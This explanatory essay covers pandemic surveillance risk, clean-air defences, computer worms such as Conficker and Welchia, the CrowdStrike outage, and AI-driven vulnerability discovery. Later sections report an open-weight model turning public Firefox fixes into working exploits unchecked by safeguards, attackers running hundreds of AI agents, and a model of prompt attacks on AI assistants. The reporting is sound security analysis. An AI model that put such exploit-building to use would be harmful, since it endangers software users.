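Esvelt argues that a dangerous virus in a remote bat colony may never infect anyone, but once scientists publish its genome with evidence that it could spread among people, anyone with the skill to make viruses could try to make it. He compares this to the spread of nuclear weapons, except that governments can guard uranium but nobody can take back published information.

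Suppose a virus has a 0.1% chance each year of starting a pandemic naturally. Identifying it can reduce the yearly risk by at most 0.1%. If 10,000 people could make it from published information, and each had a one-in-a-million chance each year of releasing it, misuse would add about 1% a year, ten times the natural risk. These numbers are invented, and much smaller ones for misuse would reverse the result, but the risk of misuse grows as more people gain the skill, while the benefit can never exceed the natural risk.

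Defenders of virus hunting have several replies:

- *Nature is the proven danger.* Animal viruses infect people all the time, while nobody is known to have started a pandemic on purpose. This is true, but the record comes from a period when few people could make a virus.
- *A genome is not a weapon.* Making a working virus takes practical skill that published papers don't convey. This lowers the risk today, but it offers less protection as the technology improves.
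- *Dangerous genomes are already public.* Scientists have published those of smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus. A longer list would still give an attacker more choices, including viruses for which no vaccine exists.
- *Scientists could restrict access to the results.* This would help, but a secret list creates a concentrated risk of its own, because a single leak would release everything at once.

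Esvelt objects mainly to the laboratory work that ranks viruses by their ability to cause a pandemic. Programmes could drop that work while still training staff and looking for new infections in people, so the two sides have more room to compromise than it might seem from their dispute.

Some critics worried more about accidents, since field workers and laboratory staff could catch the viruses they collect. In December 2021, two White House officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, advised USAID's head to shut down DEEP VZN, according to an investigation described by BMJ Group. USAID told Senate staff in July 2023 that it was ending the programme, citing its "relative risks and impact". It also decided to stop funding any search for unknown viruses before they infect people, according to DT Next's *US shuts controversial $125 mn wildlife virus hunting programme over safety*. DEEP VZN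 had received about a tenth of its money and had not started field work, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*. Its cancellation therefore provides no evidence about how useful or dangerous the search would have been.

### Cleaning the air

Esvelt favours defences that work against any airborne virus, including those nobody has identified. Ventilation replaces indoor air, filters remove particles from it, and germicidal ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of viruses and bacteria.

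Engineers measure all three in *equivalent air changes per hour*, the number of times an hour that a room in effect gets a full supply of clean air. If an infected person releases virus at a steady rate and the air mixes well, then

concentration of virus = virus released per hour ÷ (room volume × air changes per hour)

Going from one air change an hour to six cuts the concentration of virus in a room's air to a sixth. If a person had a 30% chance of infection before, in a standard model that chance falls to about 6%. The model leaves out infection at close range, where people breathe in virus before the room's air dilutes it.

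Ordinary germicidal lamps can hurt skin and eyes, so installers aim them at the air above people's heads. In schools near Philadelphia in 1941, William Wells and colleagues found that measles infected about 13% of susceptible children in classrooms with lamps and 54% in those without. Later school trials in New York State and London found much less benefit, probably because the children also met on buses and elsewhere.

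Experiments with better control over exposure give clearer results. Rod Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to groups of guinea pigs. When the air was untreated, 35% of the animals became infected, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward.

*Far-UVC*, a shorter wavelength of ultraviolet light, barely penetrates skin, so lamps can shine directly into an occupied room. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that far-UVC removed 98% of airborne bacteria from a room-sized chamber within five minutes, even though the test equipment kept releasing more. The lamps produce ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms still need some ventilation. Researchers have less evidence on the effects of long-term exposure.

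It is much harder to show that clean air prevents illness in everyday life. In a 2021 study of primary schools in the US state of Georgia, Covid-19 was 48% less common in schools that had improved both ventilation and filtration, but those schools may also have taken other precautions. A randomised trial in Australian care homes, published in 2025, found about 9% fewer respiratory infections with germicidal lamps, which could be due to chance. The lamps were only in shared areas, so residents could still infect each other elsewhere.

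A simple calculation suggests why partial coverage disappoints. Suppose clean air stops 80% of transmission in the buildings that have it, but only half of all transmission happens there. Total transmission then falls by 40%. If each case would otherwise infect 1.5 others, this lowers the number to 0.9 and the outbreak ends. If each case would otherwise infect two others, the number falls only to 1.2 and the outbreak keeps growing, although more slowly.

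Clean air is still a form of containment, since someone has to keep replacing the filters and lamps. Neglect would do less immediate damage than a failure of surveillance, because a broken lamp exposes only the people in that room. But building owners pay for the equipment, while much of the benefit goes to people the occupants would otherwise go on to infect, so owners are likely to install too little unless governments require or subsidise it.

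## Computer worms, counter-worms and mass updates

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, so an outbreak can grow much as an epidemic does. An infected computer sends messages to other addresses on the network. If a message reaches a machine with a software flaw the worm can use, called a *vulnerability*, it makes that machine run a copy of the worm without the owner clicking on anything. The copy then sends out messages of its own.

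A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw. It protects a machine only after someone installs it, and many owners are slow to do so. When the Slammer worm appeared in January 2003, a patch had been available for six months. The worm still infected about 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes.

Worms can also last much longer than outbreaks of disease. A smallpox patient was infectious for a few weeks, but an infected computer can keep searching for others to infect until someone cleans it or throws it away. The owner may never notice a worm that uses little of the computer's power, and has little reason to look for one because most of the harm falls on other people.

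### Containing Conficker

Microsoft released an urgent patch for Windows on 23 October 2008. Four weeks later a worm called Conficker began to spread through the flaw the patch fixed. In January 2009 about 30% of Windows computers were still unpatched, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 people who fought the worm. Millions of computers ran pirated copies of Windows, and their owners often avoided updates.

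Conficker linked infected machines into a *botnet*, a network of computers that one person can command remotely. Earlier botnets received commands from a few fixed web addresses, which defenders learned to shut down. Each machine infected with Conficker instead used a formula to calculate a new list of 250 addresses every day and contacted them for instructions. The worm's author could calculate the same list in advance and needed to register only one address on it. Encryption stopped anyone else from commanding the machines.

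Researchers soon worked out the formula, so they could calculate the lists too. In early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the registries that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group. Its members, mostly volunteers, registered or blocked each day's addresses before the author could use them. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, waived its fees. The group pointed many of the addresses at its own servers, called *sinkholes*, which recorded the infected machines that made contact.

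Four days after the group announced itself in February 2009, the worm's author responded with a variant that could receive updates without using the addresses. A more thorough rewrite, version C, followed within weeks.

| Version | Appeared | Addresses per day | Domain endings, such as .com | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | 250 | 5 | |
| B | December 2008 | 250 | 8 | Spread by USB stick and weak passwords |
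| C | February 2009 | 50,000 | More than 100 | Infected machines could update each other directly |

The defenders had to block every address because the author needed only one. If they missed one address in 100,000, a list of 250 addresses a day would give them a 60% chance of missing at least one in a year. With 50,000 a day, they would miss one every two days on average. But each machine with version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so only about 1% of those machines would contact a missed address that day.

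Version C was due to start using its longer list of addresses on 1 April 2009, which gave the group less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to help. Most agreed, and the group blocked every address on the first day. But in March, members had by mistake left a few of the older versions' addresses unregistered, and nearly a million computers had moved to version C. A week after 1 April, the worm's author used the direct links between these machines to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. Nearly a million people bought it, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015).

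### What the volunteers could not sustain

Almost everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought the coalition had helped prevent a major attack. They may be right, but nobody knows whether the worm's author planned one, and according to the review, the author did not seem to have tried very hard.

Members were much harsher about the effort to clean the infected machines, which one called an "absolute failure". At least five million machines remained infected. Blocking the addresses cut them off from the worm's author but did not remove the worm, so the blocking had to continue every day for as long as they stayed infected.

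The group working to contain Conficker had not planned for a long effort. Many members had full-time jobs and did the work on nights and weekends. When asked what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, members most often said to prepare for a longer effort. Nobody began one technical task that would have taken at least six months, because they didn't expect the group to last that long. Some national registries later stopped blocking the addresses used by version C of the worm. One member thought that Zeus, a botnet used for theft, had grown so large partly because everyone was busy with Conficker.

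In an earlier case, in late 2008, the security company FireEye registered the addresses that a botnet called Srizbi was using to look for new instructions. After about two weeks the company could no longer afford this work, and when it stopped, the criminals took the botnet back. Several members of the Conficker group thought two or three paid staff would have made their own work more reliable, which seems a small price for controlling millions of computers.

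Asghari and colleagues used the sinkhole records to measure how quickly infected machines were cleaned up. After six years, nearly a million were still infected. In the median country, the number fell by 37% a year after its peak, halving about every 18 months. Several countries had set up national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines, but these had no visible effect on the speed of the clean-up. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and that other customers' machines were soon reinfected.

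Some providers may have left the machines alone because Conficker no longer seemed dangerous. But a computer that still has an old worm is probably open to newer ones. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more recent and serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker records. Finland, by contrast, has had a system for warning owners and cleaning machines since 2005, and its infection rates have stayed low.

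As many as 500,000 machines were still exposed to Conficker in 2019, according to *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019). If the 2014 and 2019 estimates are comparable, the number fell by only about 13% a year over that period. The machines that were easiest to clean had probably been cleaned first, leaving those that nobody maintained.

### A worm to remove a worm

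Rodney Joffe, who led the Conficker group, complained in 2009 that the law stopped scientists from releasing countermeasures he called "the equivalent of vaccines". These would have run on infected computers without their owners' permission. Someone had tried this in 2003, with bad results.

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched in July. On 18 August an unknown programmer released a second worm, Welchia, also known as Nachi. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, explains that Welchia entered computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster if present and tried to download Microsoft's patch. It then restarted the machine and searched for others to patch. This was an attempt at a decisive fix, because Blaster could no longer infect a patched machine.

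Welchia's search for other machines caused much of the trouble. Every infected machine sent out a stream of messages to see which addresses would answer, whereas a computer downloading a patch normally contacts one server that it already knows. If 10,000 machines on a company's network each send 100 messages a second, the network has to carry a million messages a second. Traffic increased as Welchia infected more machines, even if all of them now had the patch.

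CBS News reported that Air Canada's reservation system failed and passengers at Vancouver airport had to check in by hand. In Kentucky the worm disrupted state computers that handled food stamps, child support and Medicaid, the health programme for poor people. Diebold, which makes cash machines, later said Welchia had infected machines at two banks.

The worm also nearly halted web services on 50,000 US Navy computers, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003) reports that the Navy contained it within about a day and that it reached only the unclassified part of the network. The worm also did its intended job poorly, as Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warned that it installed the patch "improperly".

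Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in a mailing-list message that week that the Navy's experience should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. One badly written worm doesn't prove that a better one would fail. A careful programmer could make a worm search more slowly, for example, but could not test it on every kind of computer it might enter or call it back after discovering a mistake.

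Police have since found a safer way to clean other people's computers. In 2019 French police took control of the server that commanded a worm called Retadup and used it to make the worm's copies delete themselves. The infected machines were already contacting that server, so the police did not have to send a program across the internet to find them, and they could stop if something went wrong. They cleaned about 850,000 computers. Antipov (2026) repeats that figure in *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* and reports that the worm is back.

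Retadup is now spreading a program called CoffeeLoader, according to Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026). Deleting a worm does not make the computer immune to it, and criminals who still have the code can start again with new servers. This is reason for caution about the takedown of Sality, a botnet that had been active for 23 years. Police disrupted it in September 2026, partly by tampering with the lists that infected machines used to find each other (Arghire, *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted*, 2026).

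### One faulty file

Legitimate security companies can change millions of computers at once with their owners' consent. This lets them respond to a new attack within hours, but a mistake can reach all those computers just as quickly.

CrowdStrike, an American company, sells Falcon, a program that watches for signs of an attack. It runs in the core of Windows so that malicious software can't easily switch it off. A serious error there crashes the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new patterns of suspicious behaviour.

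On 19 July 2024 one of these files required Falcon to check 21 items when the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st place, so the mismatch had caused no trouble. This time Falcon tried to read the missing item from memory it should not have used, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the file because it was also set up for 21 items. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024) describes the changes the company made to this software afterwards.

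CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that the file had crashed about 8.5 million machines by then. Many of them crashed again each time they started, so they could not download the correction. Staff had to go to these machines one by one, start them in a special mode and delete the file. About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online again by 29 July, as CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports.

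Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Delta Air Lines alone put its losses at about $500 million. Parametrix, which insures against such failures, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Few deliberate attacks have disrupted as many organisations in a single day as this accident did.

### Releasing updates in stages

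A *staged release* sends an update to a small group of machines first and continues only if they keep working. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those 8.5 million machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. The fault appeared almost immediately, so even a short pause would have been enough to catch it.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages. They went first to the company's own computers and then to early adopters, and other customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, according to CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report*. The pattern files skipped these stages because they were meant to counter new attacks quickly. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists added stages and checks for these files among the changes completed after the outage. Microsoft has since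 required makers of Windows security software to release updates gradually, and has begun helping them move their products out of the core of Windows.

A staged release delays the update for most machines. Suppose one update in 1,000 would crash every machine that receives it. Sending each update to 1% of machines first then prevents crashes on an average of about 0.1% of machines per update. If a crash and a successful attack do equal harm, a one-day delay is worthwhile only if it leads to successful attacks on fewer than 0.1% of machines.

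In 2003, the Welchia worm got into a Navy network that Microsoft's patch would have protected. Navy staff had spent a month testing the patch and were about to install it when the worm arrived. Captain Chris Christopher, one of the network's managers, told Route Fifty that they had been cautious: "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you." In 2026, organisations more often have to choose between testing a patch first and installing it quickly, now that AI is finding so many new vulnerabilities.

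Releasing an update in stages also reveals only the faults that appear during the wait between stages. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a company whose software manages computer networks, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The code stayed inactive for up to two weeks and did not cause crashes, so the first machines to receive it in a staged release would have seemed healthy.

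### The monoculture argument

In September 2003, a month after Welchia, the security specialist Daniel Geer and six colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Windows was itself a danger. Well over 90% of personal computers ran it, so one flaw could expose nearly all of them. They compared this to a *monoculture*, a landscape planted with a single crop that one pest can destroy. Among other remedies, they proposed limiting any operating system to no more than half of the computers in government or in a critical industry. A trade association that included Microsoft's competitors published the paper, and Geer promptly lost his job at @stake, a security company that had Microsoft as a client.

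Suppose that each operating system has a 10% chance per year of a flaw that disables every machine running it. If everyone uses the same system, there is a 10% chance of losing all the machines. If half use one system and half use another, with independent flaws, the chance of losing everything falls to 1%, but there is an 18% chance of losing half. On average, 10% of machines fail in both cases, so using different systems helps most when losing everything would be much more than twice as bad as losing half. This could be true of a city's hospitals, because those still working could take the others' patients. A single hospital that needs both systems to work would be worse off, with a 19% chance of disruption instead of 10%.

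Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, replied that a second operating system would hardly deter skilled attackers, and that real diversity would take thousands of systems, which could never work together properly. Uniformity also makes defence easier, because one company can write one patch and send it to nearly every machine, and an organisation's staff have only one system to learn and test. With ten systems, they would have ten sets of patches to install and would probably fall behind on some.

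Conficker offers some evidence on both sides. Asghari and colleagues found that infections peaked higher in countries where more people used the vulnerable versions of Windows, as Geer's argument predicts. But large differences remained after they allowed for this. Other things being equal, peaks were about 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of software piracy as in those with low rates. Pirated copies often go without updates, so this suggests that installing patches matters a great deal, although piracy rates may also reflect other differences between countries.

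Software makers can get some of the benefits of variety without giving up a common system. Modern versions of Windows arrange parts of their memory differently on each computer, so an attack that depends on finding something in a particular place may fail on most of them. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (2009) cited such *artificial diversity* in defending monocultures. Artificial diversity would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, because the faulty file made the software try to read a missing item on every machine, however its memory was arranged.

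Geer's limit on operating systems would also have been hard to apply to Falcon. The machines that crashed were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. To find this kind of concentrated risk, a regulator would have to count how many essential services depend on each supplier, even suppliers with a small share of the whole market.

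## Using AI to find and patch every software flaw

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced in April 2026 that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" against attackers. Its engineers had been using AI models to search Firefox for vulnerabilities since February. A model from the AI company Anthropic led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* notes that in 2025 a single flaw like these would have been a red alert for a program as well defended as Firefox.

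A *zero-day* is a flaw that defenders do not yet know about or have not patched. Software makers had privately accepted that they would never eliminate all of these flaws, so they tried to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them and would hesitate to use them on minor targets. Mozilla now argues that "the defects are finite" and that AI can find them all. If so, patching, normally a form of containment, could become a decisive fix.

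The argument depends on how hard flaws are to find. The main automatic method used to be *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see what makes it fail. Fuzzing reaches some parts of the code much better than others. Expert researchers find many of the flaws it misses by reading the code and reasoning about it, but these researchers are scarce and the work is slow. This favours attackers, who can spend months looking for one flaw while defenders have to look everywhere. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, attackers will gain much less from months of searching, because defenders will probably have fixed the flaw already.

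Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that people could detect and Mythos could not, which is impressive. It had also seen none that the best human researchers would have missed, but that is weak evidence of what a stronger model might find. Mozilla doubts that future models will uncover entirely new kinds of flaw, because people designed Firefox in separate parts that they can reason about. It cautions in a footnote that as AI writes more code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and flaws could then multiply faster than AI finds them.

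### What later Firefox releases show

If Firefox gained no new flaws, each search should leave fewer for the next to find. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Six months later it was still fixing dozens in every major release, according to Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026), eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) and Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026).

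| Period or release | Security fixes |
|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 21.5 |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| Late-September release | 76 |
| Firefox 158, October | 77 |
| Firefox 159, 27 October | 167 |

The two October releases contained 244 fixes, about 11 times as many as an average month in 2025. Mozilla rated 108 of the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159 as high severity and none as critical. Google fixed 52 flaws in Chrome the same week, four of them critical (Arghire, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Mozilla then released further fixes in Firefox 160.0.1.

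Published counts are a rough guide to how many flaws have been found. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla used to group many of the flaws its own staff found under a single public entry, and now publishes one entry for each. In May, a reader complained on a security blog that the notes for Firefox 150 credited Claude with only three flaws. The old practice probably accounts for the low number. Software makers do not have to publish entries for flaws they discover themselves, so a company with a short list may be disclosing less.

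A longer comparison avoids some of these problems. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that between February and late October, Mozilla released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same part of 2025. At 2025's average rate, that comes to at least 1,350 fixes, or about 115 a month excluding April. October's published total was roughly double that monthly figure. Flaws therefore showed no clear sign of running out by the autumn, although the models searching for them were also getting better.

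Researchers could estimate how many flaws remain by having two different models search the same version of Firefox. If each found 100 flaws and 50 were on both lists, each model would have found about half of the flaws, which suggests a total of 200. If only ten were on both lists, the total would be nearer 1,000. This works only if the models miss flaws for unrelated reasons. If they tend to miss the same flaws, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

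Firefox can also resist attacks while it still has flaws. It displays each website inside a *sandbox*, a restricted process that cannot freely reach the rest of the computer. An attacker normally needs one flaw to run code inside the sandbox and another to get out. If attackers had a 10% chance of holding a usable flaw of each kind, and the two chances were independent, they would have only a 1% chance of holding both. Mozilla's engineers had AI models search specifically for ways out of the sandbox, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how some of the browser's layered defences blocked the models' attempts.

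### How long a complete search would take

A mathematical result published in 2026 supports Mozilla's premise under strict conditions. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study AI systems such as assistants that read documents and use tools. An attack in their model is a prompt or conversation that makes such a system do something harmful. The same arithmetic applies to flaws in a browser, if they meet the same conditions:

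- The number of flaws, N, is fixed.
- In every round of testing, each remaining flaw has at least a chance e of discovery.
- Every repair works, and no later change undoes it.

A given flaw then survives one round with a probability of at most 1 − e, and t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − e)ᵗ. The chance that any of the N flaws survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

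chance that a flaw remains ≤ N × (1 − e)ᵗ ≤ N × exp(−e × t)

To bring this chance down to d, testers need at most

t = ln(N/d) / e

rounds, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 flaws, a 5% chance of finding each one per round and a 1% tolerance for leaving any behind, this gives ln(100,000) / 0.05 = 230.3, so 231 rounds are enough.

Doubling the number of flaws would add only 14 rounds, but a discovery chance of 2.5% would bring the total to 461. The difficulty of finding the hardest flaw therefore matters much more than the number of flaws. The end of the search is also slow. If each flaw had exactly a 5% chance of being found per round, an average of 77 would remain after 50 rounds and six after 100, and more than half the work would go into finding those last six.

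In practice, testers know neither N nor e, so they cannot tell when they have finished. A flaw with only a 0.1% chance of discovery per round would have a 79% chance of surviving all 231 rounds. A long run without new findings could mean that the software is clean or that the remaining flaws are very hard for the current model to detect.

The result no longer holds if new flaws keep appearing. Majumdar and Chavan consider AI systems that accept longer and longer conversations, which makes new attacks possible. Testers can still find and block each attack eventually, but there may never be a time when all attacks are blocked. Firefox has a similar problem because its developers change the code in every release. If each round of testing finds 5% of the remaining flaws and developers add one new flaw per round, the number of remaining flaws settles at 1 / 0.05 = 20.

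Mozilla's caveat about AI-written code is therefore central to its claim. If AI helped developers write ten times as much code with the same rate of mistakes, 200 flaws would remain at any time instead of 20. But AI can also check code before release, which Mozilla has begun to do. If those checks caught nine out of ten new flaws, the 20 would fall to two. In both cases, the checking must continue as long as anyone changes the software, so this is still containment, though possibly with a very low yearly risk.

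Repairs that each fix several related flaws speed up the work considerably. Suppose that each round of testing picks one of 1,000 flaws at random. Finding them all would take about 7,500 rounds on average. If the flaws belonged to 100 families of ten, and one repair fixed a whole family, it would take about 520 rounds. Memory-safe programming languages go further by ruling out a large family of flaws altogether.

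Even a complete search can finish too late. In the second part of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan treat each flaw as a race:

chance that the attacker finds it first = attacker's search rate / (attacker's rate + defender's rate)

If defenders search nine times as fast as attackers, the attackers still find one flaw in ten first, or about 27 out of 271. Defenders can also discourage attackers from searching at all by repairing flaws so quickly that each one is worth little to attackers. In the model, attackers stop searching once the defenders' discovery rate multiplied by their repair rate passes a certain level, so doubling the repair rate does as much to deter them as doubling the discovery rate.

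### When patching falls behind

AI can find flaws faster than people can fix them. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model this as a queue. New flaws appear at a steady average rate, defenders discover them after a delay, and each then waits for a patch. Meanwhile attackers learn about the flaw and attract others, for example by sharing tools. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if defenders meet two conditions:

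discovery rate > growth rate of attackers

patching rate − rate of new flaws > growth rate of attackers

The left-hand side of the second condition is spare patching capacity, which matters because a team that is almost fully occupied takes a long time to reach each new flaw. The table applies the formula of Cosandal and colleagues to different numbers of new flaws, scaled so that the result for eight is 1. It assumes that the number of attackers grows at a rate of 1 per period, the discovery rate is 3 and the team can patch ten flaws per period.

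| New flaws per period | Spare patching capacity | Average attacks per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 8.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 8.9 | 1.1 | 12 |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | No limit |

At 9.5 new flaws per period, the team can still patch everything eventually. But the chance that a flaw is still unpatched falls more slowly over time than the number of attackers grows, so a few flaws that wait unusually long attract so many attacks that the average number of attacks is infinite. The number of real attackers is finite, so in practice a small number of neglected flaws would account for most of the damage. Attacks also rise steeply near the limit. In the table, going from 8 to 8.9 new flaws per period increases the workload by 11% and the number of attacks twelvefold.

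A sudden search of old code is also difficult because it can overwhelm the queue. A team that patches ten flaws per period and receives eight has room for only two more. If AI found 271 old flaws at once, the team would need about 136 periods to clear them. Mozilla got through its own list by taking people off other work, and it warned other teams that they might have to "reprioritize everything else", but many smaller software projects have nobody to reassign.

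Equal progress by attackers and defenders may not keep the balance between them. In an example from Cosandal and colleagues, attacker growth is 0.15, below both the discovery rate of 0.25 and the spare patching capacity of 0.20, and each flaw suffers 34 attacks on average. When they double the capabilities of both sides, patching is easily fast enough, but attacker growth rises to 0.55, above the new discovery rate of 0.50, and the average number of attacks per flaw has no limit.

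This outcome depends on attackers drawing in others twice as fast while still taking as long as before to complete an attack and leave, which more than triples growth. If they also left twice as fast, growth would be only 0.30 and the defence would hold. In another version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in each flaw, and the average always stays finite. The example shows that equal improvements can shift the advantage to attackers, but not that they usually will. It shows more reliably that money spent on finding flaws is largely wasted once patching is the slower step.

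### Disclosures and attacks in 2026

The number of software flaws waiting to be fixed has grown very quickly. Researchers and software makers disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports these figures alongside those of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had counted more than 67,000 vulnerabilities for the year by late September. Experts projected 96,000 by the end of December. At August's rate, the total would reach about 100,000.

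Some of this increase comes from better searching rather than worse software. A handful of companies account for many of the new entries, and changes in counting like Mozilla's add to the total. A disclosed flaw is often safer than a hidden one, because a patch usually comes with it. But attacks have increased too. Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate.

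Attackers exploited well under 1% of disclosed flaws, so an organisation that could predict which ones they would choose could safely delay most patches. AI may make that prediction harder by letting attackers exploit flaws that once took too much effort. Flaws discovered with AI are also more likely than others to let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*.

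Most of the growth in attacks came from flaws that already had patches. In 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked 90 vulnerabilities that attackers used as zero-days. If those 90 are among the 127 flaws counted as exploited that year, about 70% of the 127 were zero-days. In 2026 Google did not find a surge in new zero-days. It suspects that attackers find it easier to have AI compare a program's old and new versions to work out what the patch changed.

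An AI agent from the security company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, a discovery that should have helped defenders. But within four days of the flaw's disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers using it, and five more groups were using it by the end of the week. In another campaign, which Cosandal and colleagues cite, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, which manages office printers. The agents first took control of a real machine in under four hours, and the attacker eventually broke into at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

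### Getting the patch to users

In April, the security specialist Bruce Schneier accepted Mozilla's argument, writing in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) that the technology favours defenders, provided that they can "push those patches out to users quickly". Firefox is one of the easier cases because it updates itself on most computers, but attackers may still have time to act before the update arrives.

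Firefox is open source, so anyone can read changes to its code, including security fixes that have not yet reached users. The delay between a fix appearing in the code and arriving on people's computers is called the *patch gap*. Attackers have exploited it for decades, but until recently they needed a lot of skill to work backwards from a fix to the flaw.

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether a cheap AI model could do this. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the group gave GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. GLM 5.3 is an *open-weight* model, so anyone can download it and run it without supervision. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking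 on anything.

The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. In one attempt, the model used an upcoming fix to find a flaw in how Firefox handled memory, but the browser's other protections blocked access to the file. It then worked out why its attempts were crashing and added stages until the attack worked, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

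This result has limits. The team spent more than $100,000 preparing and testing the Firefox attacks. The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after the team spent roughly another $100,000, although a stronger model or better instructions might have succeeded. The experiment is still strong evidence that a published fix can put users in danger within two days.

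Mozilla sped up its release schedule in September, before Epoch AI published these results, and now updates Firefox every week. Suppose that fixes appear in the public code at random times between releases, and that an attacker needs two days to turn a fix into an attack. Users would then be exposed for an average of 5.1 days per flaw with a release every two weeks, and 1.8 days with a release every week. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, the weekly figure rises to three days. Testing and delays in restarting the browser add to these times.

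According to Antipov, Mozilla has also gone back to keeping some of its tests secret until the patch is out, because attackers can learn how an old flaw worked from the test that checks for it. Mozilla plans to publish fixes for different layers of the browser at different times. Attackers who study the fixes would then rarely learn about a flaw inside the sandbox and a way out of it at the same time. Mozilla has not said when it will start, and it does not want the scheme to slow repairs.

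Closed software offers only partial protection against the same method. Ament and colleagues note that AI is getting better at turning compiled programs back into readable code, and that Anthropic has shown Mythos doing this with Windows updates. Attackers may soon learn almost as much from a patch to closed software as from a patch to open-source software.

### Backlogs and outages

Many machines stay unpatched for weeks. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully patched only about 54% of a set of flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and had taken a median of 32 days to do so. Google reports that 14% of the flaws attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026 were in such devices. If the first attacks come four days after disclosure, as they did with BeyondTrust, a month's delay leaves devices open to attack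 for weeks.

Organisations also need help deciding what to patch first. Many rely on the US National Vulnerability Database, whose staff add severity scores and technical details to each entry. Submissions more than tripled between 2020 and 2025, and were a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. The database had already built up a large backlog in 2024.

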